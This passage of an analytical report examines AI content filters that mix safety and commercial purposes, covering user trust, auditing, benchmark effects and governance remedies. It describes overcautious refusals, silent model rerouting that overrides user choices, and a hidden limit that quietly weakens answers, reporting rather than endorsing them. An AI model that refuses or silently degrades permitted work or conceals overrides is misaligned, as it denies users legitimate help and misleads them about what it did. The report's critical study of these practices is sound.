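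This is some evidence that occasional refusals do little damage to trust. But the typical session lasted under 17 minutes, and the participants had no stake in the general-knowledge questions. A chemist who has had a filter interrupt their work for months might react differently.

Both experiments measured reactions to refusals, but neither tested a commercial reason for refusing. Zheng and colleagues left out copyright refusals, while the chatbot in the later experiment refused because it supposedly lacked reliable information. Nahar and colleagues cite a study by Pasch in which users rated refusals on ethical grounds much lower than ordinary answers. But that comparison can't separate dislike of the reason from dislike of getting no answer. To separate them, an experiment would have to block the same request for everyone and vary only the reason and whether participants learned that the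 rule was new.

### Police access to contact-tracing data

Singapore's contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, used a phone app or a small token to identify people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. It is useful evidence about trust because its users learned that it had another purpose without being refused anything.

Many people distrusted the app from the start. In a survey reported by the South China Morning Post (2020) that May, 45% of respondents had heard of it but not downloaded it, mainly because they did not want the government tracing their movements. In June the minister Vivian Balakrishnan said the data would be used "purely" for contact tracing, according to the blog We, The Citizens. Take-up then rose to almost 80% of residents (Manila Bulletin, *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data*, 2021).

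On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could use TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* explains that this power came from the Criminal Procedure Code and also covered the national check-in system and a tracing device for migrant workers. The police had already used the power in a murder investigation. Reuters' *Singapore COVID-19 contact-tracing data accessible to police* (2021) pointed out that the scheme's privacy statement still said the data would be used only for contact tracing. The government changed the statement the same day.

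The code had allowed the police access all along, so they gained no new power that January, and the promise had been wrong from the beginning. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, asked the government when the responsible minister had learned that the code applied.

In February Parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data. During the debate, Giam asked whether the limits also covered data people had already uploaded to the health ministry, and whether the police could still access it after the pandemic (Giam, 2021, *TraceTogether and police investigations*).

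The evidence of lost trust is mostly anecdotal. Singh said the government's handling of the matter had "eroded trust from some members of the public". RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt’s Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021) summarises a news report in which some users said they would limit their use and a political scientist expected take-up to suffer, but neither the report nor Singh's remark measures what people did afterwards.

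Usage figures would not show whether trust had fallen either. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021) notes that malls and cinemas had made the app compulsory, and that the government would not reopen the country further until 70% of the population had the app or token. A resident who no longer believed the government still needed one of them to see a film. For the same reason, the rise in usage to almost 80% is poor evidence that the earlier promise had persuaded people.

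In this case, we can separate the effect of a changed purpose on trust from the effect of a refusal, but not from the effect of a new purpose that people find objectionable. Some residents may have been angry about the broken promise, and others about police access, which they would have opposed even if the government had announced it at the start.

German police used data from Luca, a private contact-tracing app, without any legal right to it. Luca recorded customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and when they visited bars and restaurants. In November 2021 a man died after falling as he left a restaurant in Mainz. Police looking for witnesses persuaded the local health authority to obtain Luca data on 21 people, according to The Local (2022).

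Federal law allowed only health authorities to see this data. The Mainz prosecutors admitted that there was "no legal basis" for the request and said they regretted it, according to The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022). Luca's maker condemned the misuse. The state's data protection commissioner, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, opened proceedings and announced them in *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reported that politicians feared the affair would help groups opposed to all pandemic restrictions.

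The Mainz request broke a rule that stayed in force, so it was misuse rather than function creep. But the difference may not have mattered much to a customer who had trusted the app, since in both countries people gave their details to fight a disease and police used those details to investigate a death.

The Luca case is even weaker evidence than TraceTogether of how much trust people lose after such a discovery, because the app already had serious problems that could have led people to delete it in 2022. AlgorithmWatch's *Vulnerability in contact tracing app Luca could have allowed attackers to “paralyze” health departments* cites an investigation by the hacker association CCC, which found that only three of 137 health offices used Luca in their daily work in April 2021. According to Liberties, security experts had also shown that a photo of a Luca key ring was enough to trace its owner's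 check-ins over the previous 30 days.

### OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations

In September 2025 some ChatGPT users discovered that a different model from the one they had chosen was answering some of their messages. OpenAI had partly announced this on 2 September. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that, whichever model the user had selected, the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which takes longer to think before it answers.

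Towards the end of the month, users found that the system was intervening far more widely. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a self-published study by lex-au, traced the rerouted messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the study found that harmless personal messages often triggered the rerouting, as did questions about the model's own persona.

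Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the system switched models for single messages, and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

"Sensitive and emotional topics" covers much more than acute distress. Even if OpenAI mentioned distress only as an example, few readers of the announcement would have expected the company to reroute ordinary personal messages.

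Paying customers were especially annoyed, because they could not turn the system off. One of them complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching to inferior models*. The switch was sometimes visible. A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes answers labelled "GPT‑5 used", but the label was on finished answers, so users learned of the switch only after it had happened.

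OpenAI had a serious safety reason for rerouting. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (late October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the older model that many of the users who complained preferred.

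The same post estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a router that caught all of them and wrongly flagged just 1% of other messages would reroute about 20 harmless messages for every correct one. In a footnote about detecting unsafe conversations, OpenAI acknowledged that "we have to tolerate some false positives". Users could therefore complain about trivial triggers even if the classifier were fairly accurate.

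These arguments justify rerouting a message, but they don't explain why OpenAI gave so little notice. A prominent notice might make a distressed person feel judged, though Turley did not give that as a reason.

OpenAI kept the router but changed parts of it. From 3 October, it sent these conversations to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that the company said handled them equally well. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show that users still had to ask which model was active. In November, the company invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit and got more than 1,200 comments within hours, many hostile to the router. The Decoder reported that users had triggered the router by venting about work or describing violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some answers now had a label naming the substitute model.

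When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o, it promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", and to "always be clear about what's changing and when". A March update to the default model cut some needless caveats. Later in the year OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that let ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. This time OpenAI described the limits along with the feature, saying that the notes are for rare, high-risk situations and that it keeps them only for a limited time.

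The router's purpose was always to protect users from harm, so its wider reach was scope expansion, not function creep. The case is evidence of how people react when a company overrides their choice with little notice, but not of how they would react to a new commercial purpose.

Users had other grievances too. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o in August and restored it only after protests. That month, Fortune (2025) reported that users distrusted GPT-5's ordinary router, which chooses between cheaper and more powerful models, and that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed the later backlash over GPT-4o's retirement partly to its replacement's colder personality.

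*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) partly separates these complaints in a study of the protests. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% were calls for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 21% were objections to interventions such as routing and safety restrictions.

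The reasons differed between the two groups of posts. Among those opposing interventions, 39% cited inadequate alternatives and 30% cited the old model's style or quality, but only 15% cited users' rights or fair treatment. Among those demanding accountability, 38% cited rights or fairness and only 6% cited style or quality. This suggests that people who dislike a filter's effects and people who feel badly treated by the company have partly separate complaints, and that more accurate routing would satisfy only some of them. The sorting may contain errors, since Wu has so far checked only the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

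### Complaints and continued use

The people who complain about filters are a small and unusual group. The #keep4o posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each. By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's following because it is a share of all ChatGPT users, while OpenAI had brought the model back for paying customers. Even so, most users probably never noticed the router. The Decoder likewise noted that participants in the Reddit session were far more engaged and technically skilled than the typical user.

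Protests about excessive caution also leave out people who want stricter filters. The parents who sued OpenAI over their son's suicide thought its safeguards were too weak, and so did many people after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. People who feel safer because a filter is strict have little reason to campaign online. A wider filter might therefore increase some people's trust and reduce others', and a measure of average trust could hide both changes.

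People don't necessarily stop using a product they distrust. In Singapore, take-up of TraceTogether rose despite widespread suspicion, though largely because people had to use it. Angry ChatGPT users were free to leave, yet only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives or how to switch. People who had already left may have stopped posting, so this doesn't show that nobody switched. Many of those who stayed thought no other model was an adequate replacement, and *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts, found that being forced to change had added to their frustration.

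Steady usage and waves of angry posts are both weak evidence of how much of its users' trust a company has kept. For a better test, researchers could ask a representative sample of users the same questions before and after they learn of a filter's new purpose, then record whether they still share sensitive information with the chatbot and believe the company's next announcement.

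## How mixed purposes make a filter harder to audit

Users who no longer believe a company's account of its filter could turn to an outside auditor, such as a regulator, academic or journalist. But auditors also depend on what the company discloses, and they need it to disclose more when a filter has several purposes.

### What an auditor needs

To check a filter properly, an auditor needs seven things:

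- the stated purpose of each category, to judge whether the rule serves it;
- the definition of each category, including what it permits, to decide whether a particular block was a mistake;
- the threshold, to see how large a safety margin the company chose;
- the action that follows a high score, because a ban costs a user more than a warning;
- the number of blocks in each category and of all requests, because 5,000 blocks would be few in a billion requests and many in ten thousand;
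- a random sample of decisions, including requests the filter let through, to estimate both kinds of error;
- a dated record of changes, to compare the filter with the one the company first described.

If a filter has only one purpose, an auditor can spot some mistakes even when the filter's definition has gaps. A weapons filter that blocks a cake recipe has plainly made a mistake, whatever its definition says. An auditor can't rely on this kind of guesswork when a filter has several purposes, because a block that makes no sense for one purpose may be intended for another.

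Suppose a chatbot's filter covers biological weapons, song lyrics and work on rival AI models, and labels every block "policy violation". In March it blocks 900 requests under the weapons rule and 100 under the other two. The company then narrows the weapons rule and widens the others, and in April the numbers are 300 and 700. The company can truthfully report that its safety filter stopped 1,000 policy violations each month, and nobody outside would know that most of the blocks now protect commercial interests.

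When a filter gives every block the same label, auditors can't count its errors because they can't tell which classifier blocked a request. Blocking a request for the chorus of a pop song is a false positive if the weapons classifier did it, but correct if the lyrics classifier did.

Anthropic once used a label almost this vague. In September 2025, its developer documentation said that a classifier stopped an answer and labelled it "refusal" when content "violates policies".

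### The reason codes on Claude Fable

When a classifier stops a request to a Fable model, developers now normally receive a reason code and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five codes, though some refusals come without a code.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cyber | The request could enable cyber harm, such as malware |
| bio | The request could enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods |
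| frontier_llm | The request could help develop competing AI models, which the commercial terms restrict |
| reasoning_extraction | The request asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer |
| general_harms | The request falls under some other part of the usage policy |
| No code | The refusal doesn't fit a named category |

A developer can use these codes to count blocks by category, and an auditor could combine counts from several developers. The codes for cyber and biological harm also make the purpose of a block clear. The `frontier_llm` code identifies the rule but not its purpose, because the documentation cites a contract and the system card cites a safety risk.

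The reasoning_extraction code is similarly unclear. A model's written reasoning is useful for training a rival model, but the rule can also block a developer who adds a "reasoning" field to a form to follow the model's logic. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and tells developers to change the prompt.

The general_harms code repeats the "policy violation" problem on a smaller scale. The code is new, as the June version of *Refusals and fallback* listed only the other four. It also said that refusals before any output were free, but Anthropic now charges for some of them. Someone who had saved both versions could spot these changes.

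Anthropic says it charges in the categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives". It therefore has error counts for each category, which are among the figures an auditor most needs, but the page doesn't give them. A low volume of false positives can also occur with a high error rate. If a classifier blocks only ten requests a day and nine are harmless, it produces few false positives, but 90% of its blocks are wrong.

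The system card for Fable 5 has a record of changes. Anthropic's entry for 11 June lists the sections it revised when it made the hidden limit visible, but it doesn't mention that the estimate of affected traffic, 0.03%, had been removed. Even a fairly careful record can therefore omit a number that an auditor would want.

### What each action reveals

A refusal is easy to notice. A fallback to another model is also visible if the company announces it, but testers have to know where to look. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch from Fable 5 to Opus appeared in a separate log event, not in the answer.

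Developers who use Anthropic's automatic fallback can also mistake some of Opus's answers for Fable's if they count only fallback markers. Once a conversation has fallen back to Opus, the system sends later messages straight to Opus for about an hour. These answers carry no marker because no classifier stopped the new messages. The usage record still shows which model ran.

When a filter silently weakens an answer, the result looks like the work of a poor model. If a hidden limit affects 0.03% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 requests will contain about three weakened answers. A tester who suspects that a particular subject is affected can send many requests about it, but would need the same model without the limit to tell whether the filter weakened the answers or the model is bad at the task.

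A publicly announced filter can cause the same confusion. When Fable 5 returned in July with its wider cybersecurity filter, the testing company Mercor repeated its programming tests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the score for debugging from system records fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while integration work fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. Mercor blamed the drop on the added safeguards, but wrote that the new release "seems to struggle with diagnosis". A reader who didn't know about the filter could easily conclude that Anthropic had released a worse model under the same name.

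A block may also depend on more than the user's request. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on several biology benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The median refusal of this kind came after the model had run four commands, and 40% came after it had opened a .h5ad file, a format common in gene research. An auditor who resubmitted the original request without the data might never reproduce the block.

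### What happened to independent test scores

GPQA Diamond is a collection of graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused many questions about biology and cybersecurity, so the company sent the refused questions to Claude Opus 4.8 (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Together, the two models scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the score was 55.56% (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*).

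Both scores are for the same questions, so the drop reflects how Vals AI treated refusals and not a loss of scientific ability. The 37.62-point difference is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly, so Fable refused at least about 38% of the questions. It answered 55.56% correctly by itself, so it can't have refused more than about 44%. Fable was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it did answer.

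A tester also could not tell from the higher, combined score whether Fable was any better than its fallback. Opus 4.8, the fallback, apparently scored 92.42% on its own, according to Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, and the margins of error are about two points.

An average over many subjects can almost completely hide a filter's effect. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with fallback on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, and 79.03% when the 23 fallback-assisted tasks were counted as failures. The difference equals 16 of the test's 267 tasks, so 16 of those 23 had succeeded.

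On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that a group at UC Berkeley helps to lead (Snorkel AI), Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the filter brought in Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the second might have been harder.

Scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 give a rough check on whether the rerouted tasks were harder. It passed 23.8% in the comparison with Fable's uninterrupted tasks and 24.0% on the whole test. If the 23.8% covers those same uninterrupted tasks, the rerouted ones were not harder for GPT-5.5, so Fable's lower score is more likely due to the switch to a weaker model.

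The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If the filter rerouted 35% of tasks, as the evaluators reported, the overall pass rate should be about 21.0%, but they reported 22.0%. They may have counted refusals or weighted tasks in a way that isn't explained in the summary.

Testers' results also depend on which questions they ask. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic's estimate was under 5% of sessions.

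Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps the questions for its verified tests secret, declined to run those tests on the model under that condition.

### Outside audits of moderation services

Researchers have more experience auditing the commercial services that websites use to screen comments. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five of these services in 2024: Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had no access to the systems' inner workings, so they sent more than five million queries and studied the scores that came back.

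They first used four collections of texts already labeled for hate speech. The table gives error rates for two of them, one of long online comments and one focused on implied prejudice and stereotypes.

| Service | Long comments: harmless flagged | Long comments: hateful missed | Implied prejudice: harmless flagged | Implied prejudice: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
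| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

In a second experiment, the researchers changed only one word in a sentence. The services gave "Being Christian is fun" an average toxicity score of 0.36 and "Being Muslim is fun" 0.42. In a third, they masked parts of wrongly classified texts to see which words had affected the score. Words such as "gay" and "jews" often made the services more likely to label harmless sentences as hate, while the services often missed hateful sentences without such words.

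Google's service scores insults and violent content, but also subjects such as finance, health, politics and religion, which complicates this kind of audit. To compare the services, Hartmann and colleagues had to decide which categories best matched hate speech, then take the highest score among them. If those categories included religion, a neutral sentence about Islam would appear as a false positive for hate, even though Google had identified its subject correctly.

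The documentation from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not explain in detail how they defined hate speech, and only Perspective offered real guidance on choosing a threshold. Websites set their own thresholds, so an audit of a service does not establish how often a particular website wrongly removes comments. Perspective, the most open of the five services, is now closing, as *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) discusses.

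A newer audit, *SITO* (2026), tested a commercial service that looks for fraud and threats to children. In its documentation, the seller described a different version of the system and acknowledged that nobody had measured the false-positive rate on harmless text.

The word-swapping method could also show whether the frontier_llm filter blocks small competitors that pose little risk. An auditor would send Fable pairs of requests that differ only in the kind of model being trained, and would have to repeat the test regularly because the company can retrain the filter. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses repeated testing on language models.

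### Reasons that companies give under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or product listing. The statement must cover the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the law or contract term involved, and the ways to appeal. Platforms also submit these statements to a public database. The rule is aimed at content that users post, not at a chatbot's answers, but the statements show what companies write when they have to give reasons.

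Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. In 99.8% of them, the platform said the content broke its terms of service rather than the law. Because terms of service forbid threats and child abuse as well as content that harms the platform's business, citing them reveals almost nothing about a rule's purpose.

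Facebook cited the same clause, section 3.2, in every statement based on its terms. Google Shopping gave more specific reasons. The most common, in 37% of such statements, was a "promotional overlay on image", or advertising over a product photo. Google Shopping supplied more than half of all statements based on terms of service, so nearly one in five of all such statements concerned these photos. The database's total is therefore a poor measure of harm prevented.

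The explanations of individual decisions were no better. Google Shopping used one standard text in 99.5% of its statements. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) concludes that platforms tend to cite their terms without saying which term a user broke or why.

The database's design is partly to blame. Platforms must assign each decision to one of 17 categories, including a catch-all for other violations of their terms. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the catch-all officially includes nudity, age restrictions and banned goods, which overlap with more specific categories. A platform can therefore choose the vague label without lying. The database also has no category for rules that don't concern harm, such as a requirement that sellers verify their identity.

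Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to match the terms of 31 services to these categories, and 21.4% of its matches were to the catch-all. This is weak evidence, because a human reader agreed with only 12% of the catch-all matches in a small sample. The overlap in the official definitions is stronger evidence. The researchers suggest requiring platforms to record whether each rule is about harm, commerce, procedure or eligibility, which would help an auditor far more than another reference to section 3.2.

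Even with better labels, auditors could not calculate error rates from the database, because it leaves out the moderated content for privacy reasons and has no record of posts that platforms did not restrict.

### Whether secrecy makes a filter more precise

Anthropic made the best case against disclosure when it withdrew the hidden limit on Fable 5. It argued that a hidden safeguard can be narrower than a visible one, which has to withstand probing.

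Hiding a filter's actions has some security value. An attacker who sees a block can reword the request and try again, learning a little more about the boundary with each attempt, so a visible filter needs a wide safety margin. If attackers can't tell whether the filter has acted, they learn much less, and a narrower margin may be enough. A reason code helps attackers further by identifying which classifier to evade.

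thezvi replied that a hidden limit also affects people it never touches. Even if it acts on 0.03% of requests, users may suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. He would prefer a visible filter that acted ten times as often, since the worst outcome would be an answer from Opus.

The case for secrecy also applies to only part of what an auditor needs. The exact rules, the threshold and examples near the boundary could help an attacker, but a category's purpose and its quarterly number of blocks would help very little. The case is also weaker when the possible harm is smaller. A song copied by getting round a rule on lyrics does far less harm than an epidemic caused by a biological weapon. When one filter covers both lyrics and weapons, a company can use the danger of weapons to justify keeping its commercial rules secret too.

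A confidential audit is one way to protect the sensitive details. The auditor would read the rules and draw a random sample from each category. They would then publish the error rates and a judgement on whether the blocks fit the stated purpose, but withhold the details an attacker could use.

Companies already give outsiders some access of this kind. Anthropic (2026) describes letting outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without training against harmful answers. The evaluators assess dangerous abilities, but similar arrangements could cover the filters. EU law also lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues found that this rule covered Google but not Perspective, and Ranucci and colleagues write that access under the rule has not proved reliable.

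A confidential audit also requires the public to trust the auditor, which is harder if the company chooses and pays them. It can go out of date quickly, as Fable 5's did when a new classifier changed its test scores within weeks of launch. Even after a good audit, an engineer would not know that the filter had weakened her answer unless the company told her.

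## Ways to limit a filter's scope

An outside audit can reveal that a filter has gained a new purpose, but by then the filter is already blocking people's requests. To prevent this, a company has to decide in advance what the filter is for and what must happen before anyone uses it for something else. European data protection law has a similar rule for personal data, called purpose limitation.

### Purpose limitation under the GDPR

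Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later using it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the rule should prevent uses people might find "unexpected, inappropriate or otherwise objectionable".

Funta and Kohlenz (2026) point out that the rule allows some new uses. Article 6(4) of the GDPR sets out a test of whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. According to Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, passing the test does not by itself make the new use lawful. An organisation can skip the test if people consent to the new use, or if a law that meets certain conditions provides for it.

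The GDPR governs personal data, so the test applies to a filter's rules only by analogy. The test may apply directly to a filter's logs, because a stored conversation often contains personal details and is linked to someone's account.

Suppose a company built a classifier against biological weapons and stored the conversations it flagged. The company now wants to use the classifier and the logs to enforce a contract term that forbids customers to build rival models. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider:

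- The link between the purposes. Preventing an epidemic has little to do with protecting the company from competition. The link would be closer if the company could show that rival models would help people make weapons.
- The context, including the relationship between the company and the user. A biologist who knows that the company checks her questions for weapons would not expect it to look for a competing product. A business that signed a contract containing the ban would be less surprised.
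- The nature of the data. The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, and conversations about biology may well contain some.
- The consequences for the person. A wrong flag under the weapons rule costs a harmless user one answer. Under the contract rule, it could cost the founder of a start-up her account and expose her plans to a competitor.
- The safeguards. The company could encrypt the logs, replace names with codes, and keep its product teams away from them.

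This reuse would probably fail the test, since the company fully controls only the safeguards and the other factors mostly count against the reuse. The outcome is uncertain because the law assigns no weights to the factors. Conaty, in *Subjects’ data and GDPR*, notes that regulators have published little guidance on compatibility since the GDPR took effect.

The test also depends on how the company described its original purpose. If it had announced from the start that it stored conversations "to enforce our terms", the contract rule would look compatible with that purpose. A regulator could still object that this purpose is too vague to count as "specified", but no equivalent rule stops a company from giving its filter a vague purpose.

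### A public register of purposes

A public register would list each category in a filter with its purpose, the action it triggers, the date it took effect and the person who approved it. A new category could not go live until it had an entry.

Anthropic already publishes a similar register, *Covered Models*, which lists the models whose abilities call for stricter data rules and the date the company designated each one. In June 2026 it had two entries, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The page shows that dated entries with rules attached are practical, although it does not list filter categories.

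A register of what each filter category is meant to catch costs little to run, but it doesn't limit a filter's scope if its entries are as broad as "enforcing our usage policy". Someone also has to compare each entry with what the classifier blocks, because the register records only what the company intends.

### Separate classifiers and actions

If one classifier covers both weapons and song lyrics, the same threshold applies to both, and retraining it for lyrics may change how it handles weapons. Separate classifiers let a company set a threshold, label and action for each purpose, and remove one classifier without changing the others.

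Anthropic used different fallback models for cybersecurity and biology when it tested Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 4.8 handled most of the blocked cybersecurity tasks, and the newer Opus 5 handled the blocked biology tasks. Having separate safeguards for each subject also lets the company relax the biology safeguards for approved scientists while leaving all the others in place.

Each extra classifier makes the filter more expensive. Even with separate classifiers, safety and commercial violations can still be mixed when the company penalizes users. If it bans accounts after a certain number of violations of any kind, a user could lose her account mostly for breaking a brand rule. To prevent this, the company would need to count violations separately for each purpose and never let commercial violations lead to a safety ban.

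### A ceiling on false positives

A company can cap the share of harmless requests that each filter category may block. If tests show that a category exceeds its cap, the company has to raise the threshold, improve the classifier or switch the category off. Anthropic used such caps when it chose thresholds for its chemical weapons filter, and China's standard caps refusals of its permitted test questions at 5%.

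Checking that a classifier's false-positive rate is below a low ceiling takes a lot of harmless examples. If the true rate is f, the chance that the classifier makes no mistakes on n independent harmless requests is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 3,000 harmless requests therefore probably has a rate below 0.1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Someone has to confirm that each request is harmless, which is expensive in a field such as toxicology.

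A ceiling on each category's error rate does not stop a company from adding more categories, and each new category adds errors. A ceiling on the whole filter's error rate limits scope better, because a team that wanted to add a category would first have to make the existing ones more accurate.

A ceiling on the share of requests a filter may wrongly block can limit its scope, but a company can evade it by widening the definition of the banned category so that wrongful blocks count as correct. An average across all users can also hide a high rate of wrongful blocks among specialists, so a chemistry filter needs a separate ceiling for chemistry questions. The ceiling should be higher where a missed request could lead to mass deaths than where the filter only enforces a brand rule.

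### Expiry dates

A filter category with an expiry date stops working on that date unless a named person renews it. Renewal should require current figures on what the category blocked and how often it was wrong, so that the people who want to keep the category have to justify it.

The British orders against counterfeit watch sites had expiry dates, and so did the EU exception that let companies scan private messages. Four companies announced that they would keep scanning the day after that exception lapsed. An expiry date in a policy therefore does little unless the software also switches the category off.

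Automatic expiry would be reckless for a bioweapons filter, because the protection could lapse if a company missed a review meeting. The company could instead set a date to review the filter's safety margin, meaning the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter, it hoped to narrow the filter "as soon as possible" but set no deadline. If it had promised to review the margin within 60 days, biologists would have known when to expect a decision, and Anthropic could still have kept the filter broad if narrowing it was unsafe.

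Renewal can become a formality. A manager who renews forty categories in an afternoon will not examine any of them closely.

### Appeals

An appeal lets a user ask a person to review a block. In a letter to a customer it had approved for cybersecurity work, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting suspected false positives. Its staff review each reported block and use the reports to refine the safeguards. Some uses, such as developing ransomware, stay blocked even for approved customers.

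OpenAI asks approved security users to contact its support staff if the filter blocks clearly defensive work. But if someone fails OpenAI's identity check, the support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant has no evidence to dispute.

Reviewing appeals takes skilled staff, and appeals reveal few of a filter's mistakes because most people who are refused one answer don't complain. A successful appeal may also reverse one block without changing the rule. For appeals to limit a filter's scope, the form has to accept complaints that the company should have no rule on the subject, as well as complaints that the classifier misread the request.

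### Verified access for professionals

Some people's ordinary work falls inside a dangerous category, so even a more accurate classifier would block their requests. With verified access, a company checks who they are and gives them a model with looser filters.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier. Specialized Access involves an in-depth review with the US government. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an approval. A security firm needs separate approval before its staff use the model on a customer's systems, and it cannot yet get approval to build the model into a product for customers.

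The Life Sciences Verification Program serves the same purpose for biologists and drug developers. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September, when Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that vetted scientists and security teams can now apply for the latest model.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). The programme is now part of OpenAI Daybreak, which has a Blue and a Red level. Individuals must pass a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks (Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*), and they also need a paid plan and a physical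 security key. An organisation's answers on the application form become part of its contract with OpenAI, so a false description of its work could put it in breach.

The security researcher Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the rules banks follow. A bank verifies a customer's identity, learns what normal activity looks like, and watches high-risk customers more closely. The comparison explains the method well, but banks carry out these checks under detailed laws and public supervision, while AI companies largely write their own criteria.

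Verified access takes applicants' time and requires them to give up some privacy. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications within seven business days, up from two in an earlier version of its guidance. Approved users can also lose access. OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue users' access because of a fault in its verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

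The programmes exclude people who cannot prove they qualify, such as a student teaching herself security or a researcher in a country where the service is unavailable. They can also weaken the pressure to improve the ordinary filter, because the professionals with the best evidence of its mistakes no longer have to use it. Verification does not help with a brand rule, such as one that blocks comparisons of phone contracts, because a user's credentials do not affect whether the comparison is safe to provide.

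### Limits on the use of logs

The 30-day retention that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 applies by default to all its Mythos-class models. The change affected businesses that previously had "zero data retention", meaning Anthropic stored nothing, but not consumers, whose conversations it already kept.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden question, hoping one gets through. A filter that checks each request and keeps no record of it would miss the pattern.

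At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic promised not to train new models on these logs or use them for "any non-safety-related purpose". By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can see a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof record shows each time they do.

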